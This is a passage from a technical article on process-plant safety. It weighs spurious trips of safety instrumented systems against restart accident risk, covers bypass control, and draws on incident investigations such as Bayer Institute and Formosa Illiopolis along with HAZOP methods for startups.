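The accident counts allow only a rough estimate of p, because the insurers' list of losses does not include the restarts that went well. The next table combines the earlier three-day restart, equal in risk to 6 or 30 days of ordinary running, with two assumed rates of severe accidents.

| Severe accidents in ordinary running | Startup twice as dangerous | Startup ten times as dangerous |
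|---|---|---|
| One in 100 years | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| One in 1,000 years | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

With one demand in ten years, these estimates fall on both sides of the 1 in 4,000 threshold, so they do not settle the choice between 1oo2 and 2oo3. They are all far below 1 in 50 and 1 in 18, so on these assumptions a second valve is worth its extra spurious trips, but a 2oo2 pair would miss too many demands to be worthwhile.

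Despite the uncertainty, the choice between 1oo2 and 2oo3 also makes little difference to safety. Even if restarts were perfectly safe, choosing 2oo3 would add only about one overflow in 49,000 years. If p were 1 in 1,000, choosing 2oo3 would prevent about one severe accident in 16,000 years. These differences are small enough that a plant can reasonably choose on cost. If a spurious trip costs $400,000, as in Cenosco's example, the 2oo3 group saves about $33,000 a year before the cost of the third transmitter.

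Lost production can cost far more than the accident risk. If p is 1 in 4,000, an accident costing $50 million adds an average of $12,500 to the cost of each spurious trip, compared with $400,000 of lost production. A limit based only on production may therefore be stricter than safety would require. Leaving out accident risk matters more where a stop costs little, such as when a unit makes a product with low demand, as the Pascagoula column did. The method then gives the company little reason to prevent a trip, although the restart may be just as dangerous.

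### What nuclear power has measured

US nuclear power plants keep unusually good records of their trips. An automatic or manual reactor trip, also called a scram, pushes control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off heat, so the plant must keep cooling it. Risk analysts therefore treat an unplanned trip as an initiating event, the first step in a sequence that could lead to an accident.

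*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) reports 41 initiating events in 2022, of which 34 were "general transients". That category includes spurious trips, turbine trips and manual trips that had no direct effect on heat-removal systems. In the other seven, the plant lost feedwater or its usual means of removing heat.

Plants can count their trips, but they need models to estimate p, the chance that a trip damages the core. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, a paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reported how many trips a year would raise the expected frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 a year. The analysts increased only the common kinds of trip and left rare events, such as a loss of outside power, at their usual rates. In one model of the Brunswick plant, trips had to rise from 2.8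 to 7.3 a year. Dividing the added risk by the 4.5 extra trips gives a p of about 1 in 450,000. The same calculation gives 1 in 390,000 for San Onofre and 1 in 640,000 for Perry.

The figure varies considerably with the plant and the kind of trip. For trips in which a plant loses its normal way of removing heat, Travers's results imply a p of about 1 in 440,000 at Brunswick and 1 in 69,000 at Palo Verde. At most reactors of Palo Verde's type, operators have a backup: they can pump water into the reactor and release it through relief valves. Palo Verde's design does not allow this, so the plant relies entirely on its auxiliary feedwater.

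The regulator also calculates this chance for real events. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines the conditional core damage probability as the chance that a particular event would have led to core damage, given what happened and which equipment failed. For a trip, this is the nuclear equivalent of p. Since 1988 the program has left out trips with no loss of safety equipment, because their risk is relatively low in most cases.

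At a p of 1 in 450,000, the 1oo2 transmitters in the level example would be safer than the 2oo3 group unless demands came less often than once in about 1,100 years. It would be unwise to use this nuclear estimate for a refinery. It covers what happens after the trip but leaves out the later restart, and the insurers found far more large losses during startups than during equipment trips. Reactors also have several backup cooling systems designed for the period after a trip, while a chemical plant may depend on its crew, its steam supply and a written procedure. Core damage is also much rarer than a refinery fire, and a SIF may be there to prevent something far less severe. These differences suggest that p is higher in process plants, though they do not show by how much.

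Process plants can adopt the nuclear regulator's method of setting a limit more readily than its numbers. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) sets thresholds of 3, 6 and 25 unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or about a year's running. The first identifies plants that trip more often than most others. The upper two come from risk studies, and the regulator takes increasingly strong action against a plant that exceeds them.

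A process company could similarly choose how much accident risk it will accept from spurious trips and divide that by p. Suppose it accepts one restart accident in 4,000 years at a site with 50 SIFs. If p is 1 in 4,000, the site can have one spurious trip a year, or 0.02 a year for each SIF. The level function would exceed that limit even with a single valve, when its STR is 0.09. If p is 1 in 40,000, the limit for each SIF rises to 0.2, and the design with 2oo3 transmitters and two valves meets it with an STR of 0.17.

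### Whether people become slow to stop

A company that treats every stop as a hazard may discourage its operators from stopping when they should. Some nuclear industry representatives raised this problem soon after the NRC began to count trips. The NRC reported in 2000 that they objected to counting manual trips because it could "send the wrong message" to managers and operators, and an operator might then hesitate during an event that called for a manual trip.

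NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) describes how the regulator responded to the objection by testing a different indicator for six months. The NRC says it kept the old one because the replacement would probably have missed some trips, and fixing that would have made the count more complicated. Neither reason shows whether operators had become reluctant to trip the plant. The indicator still counts manual and automatic trips alike, according to a paper from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2026).

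Clarke raises the same concern for refineries and chemical plants. Clarke mainly argues that transient operation is dangerous, but also recommends a culture in which operators face no penalty for shutting down a unit when the situation has become too ambiguous for comfort. These positions are compatible because an operator deciding whether to stop has different information from an engineer designing a trip.

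Suppose an operator sees readings that make no sense and there is a 1 in 100 chance that carrying on will end in a severe accident. If p, the chance that stopping and restarting will cause one, is 1 in 4,000, stopping is 40 times safer. Operators who face this situation 100 times and stop every time will prevent one accident on average, while the restarts will cause an average of 0.025. The other 99 stops will look unnecessary afterwards, and a manager who judged the operators by outcomes would penalise them for those good decisions.

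The designer can reduce unnecessary stops by providing better evidence in advance, which the operator cannot do. With one transmitter and one demand in ten years, about 70% of high readings are real, so the logic solver should trip the plant. If two other transmitters read normal, the chance that the level is really high falls below 1 in 4,000, assuming the three fail independently. The 2oo3 group avoids a spurious trip because it has this extra information. An operator with ambiguous readings lacks it, and waiting for it may use up the time left to act.

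Warning operators about dangerous restarts conflicts with relying on them to stop the plant, for example when the logic solver responds to a failed transmitter with an alarm instead of a trip. If the warnings made operators miss one more demand in every 100, that would add 0.01 to the PFD of that protection, which is 13 times the entire PFD of the 2oo3 transmitters. A company can reduce the danger by applying its limits to the spurious trips of each SIF and keeping operators' precautionary stops out of performance targets. It should still record those stops, because a unit that often confuses its operators may need better instruments.

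## Reducing spurious trips and controlling bypasses

A limit on spurious trips applies to one SIF, but a manager usually notices that the plant has stopped, which can happen for other reasons. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) therefore distinguishes three events. In a spurious operation, one element of the SIS acts without a demand, as when a level transmitter wrongly reads 95%. In a spurious trip, the SIS carries out a whole SIF without a demand. In a spurious shutdown, all or part of the process stops needlessly.

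With three level transmitters in a 2oo3 arrangement, one false high reading is a spurious operation, and the plant keeps running. If a second transmitter fails before technicians have repaired the first, the feed valve closes, which is a spurious trip. If the next unit then runs out of material and has to stop, that is a spurious shutdown. A buffer tank between the units might prevent the shutdown by giving operators time to confirm that the level is normal and reopen the valve.

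Lundteigen and Rausand's diagram of shutdown causes also includes process equipment failures, human errors and trips of other SIFs. Extra level transmitters will not prevent shutdowns caused by a pump that keeps breaking down. The diagram does not show how common each cause is, so a plant has to work that out from its own records before spending money on a remedy.

### What the remedies cost

More reliable equipment does not prevent trips caused by false demands, such as sunlight or a welder's flame in view of a flame detector, because a working SIF responds to them as it would to a real demand. With a PFD of 0.01, it trips on 99% of them. Voting helps only if the detectors monitor different things, since two detectors facing the same welder will both signal a trip.

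Engineers can shield a detector from the sun, but the shield may also hide a real fire. During welding, the crew can bypass the detectors, but this removes the automatic protection just when someone is working with a flame, so another person has to watch for fire. To avoid trips from very short signals, such as electrical noise, the logic solver can be set to trip only after the reading has stayed high for, say, 10 seconds. The level function can easily tolerate this delay because it has 5 minutes between the trip point and an overflow, but a fast reaction may not leave enough time.

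Loss of air or power is a common cause of trips because most functions de-energise to trip. A second power supply with a battery keeps the logic solver running through a short interruption, and a small air tank keeps a valve open. Neither prevents the SIS from closing the valve on a real demand. But with the backup supply, a site-wide power cut no longer stops the plant automatically, so the logic solver must trip it on the loss of cooling or flow.

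Designers can also fit two solenoid valves, arranged so that air escapes only when both lose current. A single burnt-out coil then doesn't close the feed valve, but either solenoid valve can prevent a real trip by sticking. The feed valve in the earlier example had a PFD of 0.053. If a quarter of its hidden failures came from the solenoid valve, adding a second one would raise the PFD to 0.066.

Technicians cause trips during testing when they work on the wrong transmitter or forget to bypass the right one. If one test in 50 caused a trip, yearly tests would add 0.02 spurious trips a year to the 0.044 that a single transmitter causes by itself. Testing only during turnarounds, when nothing is running, would avoid these trips, but with four years between turnarounds, the transmitter's PFD would rise from 0.0088 to 0.035. Clear labels and a written procedure that covers one channel at a time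 are a better first step because they do not weaken the protection.

A trip setting may also be too close to normal operation. Suppose surges from upstream sometimes lift the level in the vessel to 91% before the controller brings it down. A trip at 90% then stops a plant that would have recovered. Raising the setting to 95% prevents this, but cuts the time between the trip and an overflow from 5 minutes to 2.5. If the transmitter also reads 3 percentage points too low, the true level at the trip is 98%, which leaves 1 minute. That is still enough for a valve that closes in 5 seconds, but a valve that closes in 30 seconds to avoid a pressure surge would use half of that minute.

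Alternatively, operators could run the vessel at 50% instead of 60%, so that the same surges peak at about 81%. This brings the vessel closer to running empty, which is also dangerous if gas can escape through the liquid outlet, as it did in the 1987 explosion at Grangemouth. Engineers should first check whether tuning the controller better would reduce the surges.

Tampering can also stop a plant. In 2017, intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, into the SIS of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some of the safety controllers detected a fault and went to their safe state, which shut down part of the plant although the process was not in danger. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains that the standard's second edition made a security risk assessment of the SIS compulsory in 2016.

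### How false trips lead to disabled ones

Lundteigen and Rausand list loss of confidence in the SIS among the effects of spurious activation. If a function has one demand in ten years but trips spuriously once a year, about ten of every eleven trips are false. A crew that assumes the next trip is false will usually be right.

Staff lost trust in both an alarm and a trip at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, where a vessel exploded in August 2008. According to CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the unit had an analyser that sampled the air at 16 points for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic ingredient. The analyser began to give spurious alarms in May, and technicians had not fixed it by August, although the storage tank beside the unit remained in use. On the night of the explosion, staff in the company's emergency centre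 did not know that the analyser was off and took the lack of alarms as a sign that no gas had escaped.

The trip was on the unit's centrifuges, which separate pesticide crystals from solvent. A faulty relay spuriously tripped both machines whenever operators tried to run them together. The high-level trip also kept stopping them, and operators thought the two problems were connected, so they bypassed the high-level trip and ran the centrifuges by hand. But the level really was too high, because the pesticide had stayed dissolved in the solvent instead of forming crystals. The bypass removed a warning of the fault that led to the explosion.

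The effect of a bypass on the PFD is easy to calculate. If a function is in bypass for a fraction u of the time, and demands are equally likely at any time, then

effective PFD = u + (1 − u) × PFD.

Bypassing the single level transmitter, which has a PFD of 0.0088, for 1% of the year (about 88 hours) raises the effective PFD to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0088 = 0.019. The function then fails on about one demand in 53 instead of one in 114, and drops from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1.

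The next table applies the formula to the transmitters from the voting example. In the last row, only one of the three is in bypass, and the other two must both read high to trip the plant.

| What is in bypass | No bypass | 8 hours a year | 88 hours a year | One month a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only transmitter | 0.0088 | 0.0097 | 0.019 | 0.091 |
| All three in a 2oo3 group | 0.00075 | 0.0017 | 0.011 | 0.084 |
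| One of the three in a 2oo3 group | 0.00075 | 0.00076 | 0.0009 | 0.0021 |

A more reliable function loses more from a bypass. The group drops out of the SIL 3 band if all three transmitters are bypassed for more than about two hours a year, and with a month of bypass it is hardly better than a single transmitter bypassed for as long. Bypassing one transmitter at a time keeps nearly all of the protection, which is another advantage of having three.

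A PFD calculation may not include unavailability due to downtime. In the PDS handbook, Hauge and colleagues treat the two as separate measures, so a reader has to check whether a quoted figure includes both.

Disabling a trip that often activates spuriously can be more dangerous than keeping it, even though restarts are hazardous. Suppose the level function trips spuriously once a month, there is one demand in ten years and p, the chance that a stop and restart causes a severe accident, is 1 in 4,000. With the function on, the expected number of severe accidents is 12/4,000 from restarts plus 0.1 × 0.0088 from missed demands, or about 0.004 a year. With the function off and nothing in its place, it is 0.1 a year, about 26 times as high. The plant should repair such a function quickly, but it should not run without protection in the meantime.

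### Trips that have to be off during a startup

Some trips would make it impossible to start the plant. A pump may have a trip that stops it when the flow is too low, but the flow is always zero before the pump starts. Similarly, a trip that shuts off a furnace's fuel when there is no flame would prevent anyone from lighting it. Designers therefore provide a startup bypass, which disables such a trip until the process has had time to reach its normal range.

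The formula above assumes that demands are equally likely at any time, but they are more likely than usual while a startup bypass is on. Suppose the bypass is on for 1% of the year but 20% of demands occur during that time. The function then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0088 = 0.21 of all demands, or about one in five, instead of the one in 53 that the formula gives.

A good startup bypass covers as few trips as possible and ends automatically. For the pump, the logic solver could ignore low flow until the flow passes the limit or 30 seconds have gone by, whichever comes first. If the flow is still too low after 30 seconds, the pump stops. The period needs to be long enough to avoid spurious trips at startup but short enough to prevent damage from running dry. Trips that do not conflict with the startup, such as one on high pressure, stay on throughout. For some measurements, designers can change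 the limit temporarily instead of removing it.

At Bayer, operators bypassed an interlock during startup instead of meeting its conditions. An interlock blocks an action until conditions are safe. The vessel that exploded, the residue treater, held about 17,000 litres. It destroyed leftover methomyl, a pesticide, in waste solvent so that the plant could burn the solvent as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel about 30% full with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135°C before adding any waste, so that the methomyl would decompose as fast as it arrived and not build up. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut if the liquid was too cold or was not circulating.

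More than one operator told CSB that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some operators had therefore got used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the feed valve when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the required temperature. Heat from the first methomyl to decompose then brought the solvent up to temperature. This had worked in earlier startups, but only because the vessel already held plenty of hot, clean solvent.

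In August 2008 the plant was restarting after a long stop to replace the vessel and the control system. The staff skipped filling the vessel with solvent and heating it. At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve to the nearly empty vessel with the temperature interlock bypassed. The programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. Because crystallisation had failed, the waste contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22% or so. When operators started the circulation pump that evening, the liquid was at 60 to 65°C.

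The temperature then rose by about 0.6°C a minute. The steam valve to the heater was closed and the heat was coming from the decomposition, but the rise looked to the operator like the heater working normally. At 10:25 p.m. a high-pressure alarm sounded, and the operator sent two colleagues to check for a blocked vent. The vessel exploded eight minutes later, and both died.

Operators usually bypassed the interlock to gain the last few degrees, but the bypass removed the temperature limit entirely. A working interlock would have kept the feed out of a cold, empty vessel. Operators would have had no reason to bypass it if engineers had repaired the heater, or had shown that a slightly lower temperature was safe and changed the setting.

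The company's 2005 hazard study had missed the problem because the team assumed that the interlocks were always on. CSB later recommended that Bayer's hazard studies specifically examine the risk of people intentionally bypassing safeguards (recorded in CSB, 2017). This advice is useful for any startup study, because operators may know a shortcut that is not in the procedure.

### Time limits, authorisation and substitute protection

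The second edition of IEC 61511 added requirements, according to Derbyshire, that a company define how long the SIS may be bypassed for repair or testing while the process runs, and provide compensating measures during that time. A related clause, quoted in a Schneider Electric product document, permits continued operation only if a hazard analysis has found that these measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must also know what to do before and during a bypass and before removing it.

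The standard leaves the time limit to the company. In a podcast on these clauses, Ed Marszal, head of Kenexis and a longtime member of the American committee on the standard, recommends using the repair or test time already assumed in the PFD calculation. For repairs, that time is often 72 hours. Marszal traces the figure to a device that fails at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday and waits for the day shift on Monday.

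A 72-hour limit on each bypass is reasonable for repairing rare faults, but not if the plant bypasses the same equipment routinely. If the self-tests find 6 dangerous faults per million hours, repairs that each take 72 hours add only about 0.0004 to the PFD. Bypassing the same transmitter for 72 hours every year adds 0.008, which nearly doubles its PFD. A plant therefore needs to track the total time in bypass as well as the length of each one. It also has to decide in advance whether the process stops when the limit is reached or a more senior manager has to approve an extension.

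The best substitute is another device that does the same job. If there isn't one, a person has to do it. Marszal says the instructions must state which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what action to take, and that the company must check whether a person can do this in time. In the level example, someone who starts to act at 70% has 15 minutes before the vessel overflows. If that person fails one time in ten, the effective PFD with 88 hours of bypass is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0088 = 0.0097, about half the figure without a substitute. The person needs a reading that does not come from the bypassed transmitter, and should not also be busy with a restart.

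The bypass switch needs protection, for example a key lock or password. According to Kenexis, a separate key switch for each sensor is secure but expensive and slow to use. A common alternative is a software switch that works only while a single "bypass enable" key is turned on, but people may leave that key on for far too long. Similarly, bypassing a safety interlock at Bayer required a password that operators did not have, but according to the CSB, supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems that caused trouble during startup.

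Engineers can also use the computer that programs the SIS to force a signal, for instance by fixing a level reading at 50% whatever the transmitter measures. IEC 61511 allows this only under strict conditions, including written procedures and controlled access. Marszal reads the clause as permitting forcing for maintenance but not as a way to run the process.

### A bypass built for emergencies

At the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, operators could bypass an interlock with an air hose. The plant made PVC in large reactors from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas that is a liquid under pressure. The interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve shut when the pressure was above about 0.7 bar. Borden Chemical, the previous owner, had created an emergency procedure for a reactor whose pressure was rising out of control. Operators would open the bottom valve and connect the reactor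 to an empty one to lower the pressure and avoid a release to the air. The interlock would have prevented this, so Borden added quick-connect fittings that let an operator open the valve directly with an emergency air hose.

The CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs what probably happened on 23 April 2004. An operator who had washed out one reactor went downstairs to drain it, but walked to the reactor in the same position in another group of four. That reactor was full and at nearly 5 bar. Its bottom valve would not open because the interlock was working. The operator probably thought the valve was faulty and the reactor held only water, and so connected the air hose. The lower floor had no display of the reactor's status, and operators there did not normally carry radios, so checking meant climbing the stairs.

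About 6.8 tonnes of vinyl chloride escaped. The bypass gave no signal that it was in use, so the operators upstairs probably believed a valve had failed. They stayed to try to lower the pressure, and the gas exploded within about five minutes, killing five people.

The procedure required a supervisor to authorise use of the hose but not to be present. In 1992 a hazard study recommended direct supervision of every bypass and a system that needed a supervisor's key, but the company adopted neither. A second study in 1999 accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient. In February 2004, an operator used the hose without permission and emptied the wrong reactor into another tank, which released vinyl chloride through a vent. The plant retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a new bypass design. Staff met several times but could not agree on one, and the old hoses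 were still in place three weeks after the deadline.

After the explosion, Formosa's other PVC plants began to require a manager's signature, alternative safeguards and a new review every 24 hours for each bypass. The CSB thought such a policy, together with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the accident. At the company's Delaware City plant, each reactor's bottom valve had two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator held the other. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, although the policy required leaving it. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and released more than a tonne of vinyl chloride.

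## Preparing and carrying out a restart

At both Formosa plants, an operator did a familiar job on the wrong reactor. A restart involves dozens of jobs, many of them unfamiliar, and the crew does them while the company is losing production. Companies therefore set a fixed order for the work and require someone to confirm each stage before the next one begins.

### From the stop to normal running

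The crew first has to find out why the plant stopped. In the overfilling example, if the feed valve shut while all three level transmitters read 60%, the fault is probably in the valve, its air supply or the logic solver. If two transmitters read above 90%, the level was almost certainly high. Real demands cause 0.1 trips a year and false readings from the 2oo3 group only 0.0022, so about 98% of the trips that begin with high readings are caused by a real high level. A crew that assumes a nuisance trip and reopens the feed valve would keep filling a vessel with a blocked outlet.

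The process safety engineer Trish Kerin, in Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), recommends having a troubleshooting guide as well as the usual startup and shutdown guides, which may not cover the situation after an unplanned stop.

Next, operators confirm what each vessel contains and how each valve is set. CSB's *Safety Digest* on startups and shutdowns recommends written checklists and diagrams for valve positions. A single valve in the wrong position can cause a serious accident. During a startup at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, in 2023, an open valve let the process fluid flow around a fired heater instead of through it. A heater tube ruptured, and the resulting fire badly burned an employee and caused about $350 million in damage, according to Chemical Engineering's *CSB issues final investigation report on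 2023 Marathon plant fire*.

Suppose a unit has 400 manual valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the wrong position after a turnaround. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 33%. If a second person checks every valve and finds nine out of ten errors, the chance falls to about 4%. The improvement is smaller if the second person relies on the first person's checklist.

Workers can also leave objects inside equipment during a turnaround. HazMat Nation's *Final Report on Massive Ethylene Oxide Explosion* covers the 2023 accident at Dow's plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, which released about 14 tonnes of toxic ethylene oxide. Workers had left work lights in a drum, and the lights broke up after the restart, which led to the explosion.

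Technicians then repair and test the instruments, although the trip has already tested part of the SIS. If the feed valve closed within 5 seconds, the valve, its solenoid and the wiring between them work, but the valve may still leak. The trip gives much less information about a transmitter that read normal throughout. After changes to the control system, technicians need to test the whole chain from transmitter to valve. Bayer staff had not tested and calibrated the equipment before restarting the pesticide unit that exploded in 2008.

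The pre-startup safety review (PSSR) brings these checks together. Someone with the authority to delay the startup signs to confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are ready and the crew is trained. According to the CSB digest, Bayer did not apply its standard PSSR to the redesigned control system. After a turnaround, different teams finish at different times, so a plant may review the work in parts. Kerin accepts this if there is one final check of everything, because each team may otherwise assume that another has dealt with a missing item. While walking around a gas plant shortly before the final PSSR, Kerin noticed a flange, a bolted pipe joint, without its gasket. A check of every joint that workers had opened found nine or ten with no gasket, and none of these joints would have held pressure.

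People who have no part in the startup should leave before it begins. In 2018, a relief system at Kuraray America's plant in Texas released ethylene into the air near workers. Steve Owens, CSB's chair, said the company should have moved them away when the reactor's high-pressure alarm sounded (Inspectioneering, *CSB releases final report and incident animation for the 2018 ethylene release*, 2022). CSB's report on the accident (2022) listed the presence of nonessential workers during startups and upsets as a safety issue. Clearing the area beforehand is easier than evacuating it during an alarm, when the crew is busy and may hope to bring the process back under control.

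Those who stay need experienced support. The CSB digest recommends supervision by technically trained staff during startups, practice on simulators, and limits on working hours, since tired people judge their own fatigue badly. It also recommends communication with feedback, such as having field operators repeat an instruction before acting on it. Clarke suggests testing operators every year on emergency procedures, including a hot restart, and drilling each operator on every main scenario at least once every three years.

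The crew starts the plant in steps, with hold points where they wait until someone has confirmed a stated condition. Suppose the vessel in the overfilling example holds 100 cubic metres, and operators feed in 1 cubic metre a minute and let out 0.4 cubic metres a minute. After 30 minutes the level should have risen by 18 percentage points. If the transmitters show a rise of only 5 points, either liquid is leaving by another route or the transmitters are wrong, and the feed should stop until the crew knows which. The CSB digest recommends displaying this kind of material balance on the control screen. The operators at Texas City did not have such a display in 2005.

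Last, the crew returns every bypassed trip to service. Startup bypasses should end automatically, but technicians may have bypassed other trips for repairs during the shutdown. Each of those trips has to be working before the step that could make it necessary. For example, the high-level trip needs to be on before any feed enters the vessel.

### After an emergency stop

During a planned shutdown, operators cool, drain and purge the equipment in a known order, leaving it in the state the startup procedure was written for. After an emergency stop, the valves are wherever the SIS put them and the vessels still hold their contents. In the overfilling example, the restart begins with a vessel 90% full, a blocked outlet and perhaps hot liquid in the pipes. A procedure that starts with "confirm that the vessel is empty" does not cover these conditions.

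The crew has to choose between restarting the partly shut-down plant and completing the shutdown first. Restarting at once avoids a large change in temperature, but it is safe only if the material has not changed and the crew can trust its instruments. Engineers should decide in advance how long each section can stand idle and still be restarted directly, because a night crew will not have time to calculate it.

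In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, at sites with large enough quantities of hazardous chemicals. Employers must have written operating procedures for emergency shutdowns, and for startups after an emergency shutdown or a turnaround. They must also carry out a pre-startup safety review (PSSR) for new facilities, and for modified ones if the change is significant enough to alter the plant's process safety information.

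A restart after a spurious trip with no modification therefore doesn't legally require a PSSR. The crew still needs answers to the same questions, but the review can be much shorter and focus on what the stop changed. It might cover the valves that moved, the devices that failed, the contents of each vessel and any bypass added since the trip.

### Why an ordinary HAZOP misses these hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through the plant's piping drawings. For each section, the team states what should happen, such as a certain flow from one vessel to another, and applies guide words like "no", "more" and "reverse". For "no", the team asks what could cause no flow and what would happen as a result.

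Hazard studies usually start from a plant in normal running, with its valves in their normal positions. A piping drawing does not show the order in which people open those valves, so a team that works from it can miss errors of sequence or timing. Clarke points out that neither of the hazard studies at Formosa's Illinois plant covered reactor cleaning. At Williams Geismar, the team studied the new heater valves after they had been installed, and the study seems to have left out switching from one heater to the other.

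Repeating an ordinary HAZOP may not help. According to Ostrowski and Keim in Chemical Processing, a plant that manages its modifications well usually gets far fewer findings after two or three rounds. This could mean that few hazards remain, or that the team is asking the same questions about the same drawings. Ostrowski and Keim's employer, ExxonMobil, responded by studying procedures instead.

### ExxonMobil's HAZOP for transient operations

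The company schedules this study after a unit's second ordinary HAZOP and also uses it when planning turnarounds. The team resembles an ordinary HAZOP team, but Ostrowski and Keim recommend two operators, preferably from different shifts. The operators should know how people do the work in the field, which may differ from the written procedure.

To choose the tasks, the leader, operators and process engineer first list activities that could suddenly release hazardous material. The full team then reads reports of past incidents, reviews concerns raised by employees and contractors, and asks about risky practices that nobody has written down. They may add or remove tasks as a result. If a risky task has no procedure, the team records that as a finding.

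**Reviewing the steps.** The operators explain the task while the process engineer follows it on the drawings. The team scans the whole procedure for formatting faults, such as steps that do not begin with an action. It then divides the procedure into sequences of related steps and asks whether a deficiency in each sequence could have serious consequences. If not, the team marks the sequence as reviewed. If so, it asks the same question about every step in the sequence and applies guide words to the steps where a deficiency could have serious consequences.

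There are 20 guide words. The table below applies four of them to opening the feed valve in the overfilling example.

| Guide word | What the team checks | Question for the feed valve |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Who does the step, and how many people it needs | Can one operator open the valve and watch the level? |
| What | Whether the procedure states the purpose of the steps | Does the operator know that the aim is a steady level, not a full vessel? |
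| When | Whether order or timing matters | Has someone opened the outlet first? |
| How long | How long an action must continue | How soon should the level begin to rise? |

For each weak step, the team also has to decide whether a procedure is the right protection. The step may need a clearer instruction or a warning, or it may need an interlock or different equipment. A warning has to state the hazard, the action that avoids it and the consequence of ignoring the warning.

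The team spends two to four hours walking the unit, either early on or later, when it can check questions that arose from the procedures. It looks at labels, the arrangement of valves that people must operate in sequence, and whether someone adjusting a valve can see the matching meter. It also asks whether operators could find and isolate equipment in an emergency. The walk could reveal a confusing layout like Formosa's.

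By 2010, more than 90% of ExxonMobil's manufacturing sites had completed a first study. In late 2008 the company analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 studies, an average of 44 per study, for common problems. Some findings required new hardware or software, and others required rewording. The findings are not broken down by severity, so the total mainly shows that the method finds things to improve in units that have already had ordinary HAZOPs.

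### Safety critical task analysis and the CCPS guidelines

Safety critical task analysis, which dates from the early 2010s, examines how people could fail at a task. Analysts begin with the main hazards and identify the tasks that could cause them or protect against them. They break each task into steps and identify the possible errors. They then choose protection using the hierarchy of controls, which ranks removing a hazard above engineered protection, and engineered protection above procedures. Finally, they check that the measures become part of the plant's normal management.

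At Williams Geismar, for example, the critical task was bringing the standby heater into use, and the error to prevent was letting in hot water while the propane valves were still shut. The best protection would be a pipe layout that never isolates the heater from its pressure relief. The next best would be an interlock that blocks the hot water until the propane valves are open, followed by a written checklist. Clarke believes this analysis would have identified the risk, but adds that many organisations still don't carry it out properly.

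ExxonMobil's method involves checking an existing procedure for omissions, so it suits a plant that already has many procedures. Task analysis takes longer for each task but examines human error more directly. Plant staff could use the ExxonMobil method to find the riskiest steps and then analyse those in detail.

The 2021 CCPS guidelines place such studies within a wider system for managing startups and shutdowns. They distinguish emergency shutdowns that end in the normal idle state from those that end in a different safe state, after which an ordinary startup procedure is unsuitable. They list what construction, commissioning and operating teams should hand over to each other, and include a checklist for lost utilities and steps for managing unexpected situations during startup. They also cover recovery without a shutdown. In one of their cases, a process appeared to have recovered before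 a runaway reaction and an explosion.

### Whether these methods reduce accidents

The evidence for these methods mostly concerns the hazards they find. Ostrowski and Keim write that their method has proven its value, but they count findings and completed studies, not accidents before and after its use. Clarke supports task analysis by citing accidents it might have prevented. These are reasonable evidence that the method's questions are the right ones, but they do not measure how often it succeeds.

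An ExxonMobil refinery in California had an explosion in 2015, years after the company introduced its method. A valve that served as a barrier failed, and hydrocarbons reached a part of the unit that normally holds only air. CSB concluded that the unit had been operating without proper procedures, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*. The study is supposed to find missing procedures, so either the team missed this one, nobody acted on the finding, or the team never studied the operation. We cannot tell from one accident whether the method lowered the company's overall rate.

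Severe accidents are too rare for most companies to measure a method's effect on them themselves. Suppose a company has 40 plants, each averaging one severe restart accident in 100 years, so it expects four in a decade. If it adopted a method that had no effect, there would still be a 24% chance of two or fewer accidents in the next ten years, and managers might think they had halved the rate. Counting smaller errors per restart, such as valves found in the wrong position at the final check, would let the company judge a method sooner, provided that crews keep checking just as carefully.

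### The furnace at Monaca

Shell's plant at Monaca, Pennsylvania, makes ethylene by heating ethane in seven furnaces. A quench tower then cools the hot product, called cracked gas. Coke, a solid residue, collects at each furnace in a large vertical pipe called a coke trap. According to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026), Shell decided in April 2025 to clean all seven traps for the first time since the plant opened.

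*Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) describes how workers isolated Furnace 5 by closing two motor-operated valves in series between the furnace and the tower. They finished cleaning on 3 June. The next day, a process control engineer who had limited knowledge of the process and had never done this task was to open the valve on the tower side. The valve on the furnace side had to stay shut for the time being, because the furnace's pilot flames were lit and four other furnaces were sending flammable gas to the tower.

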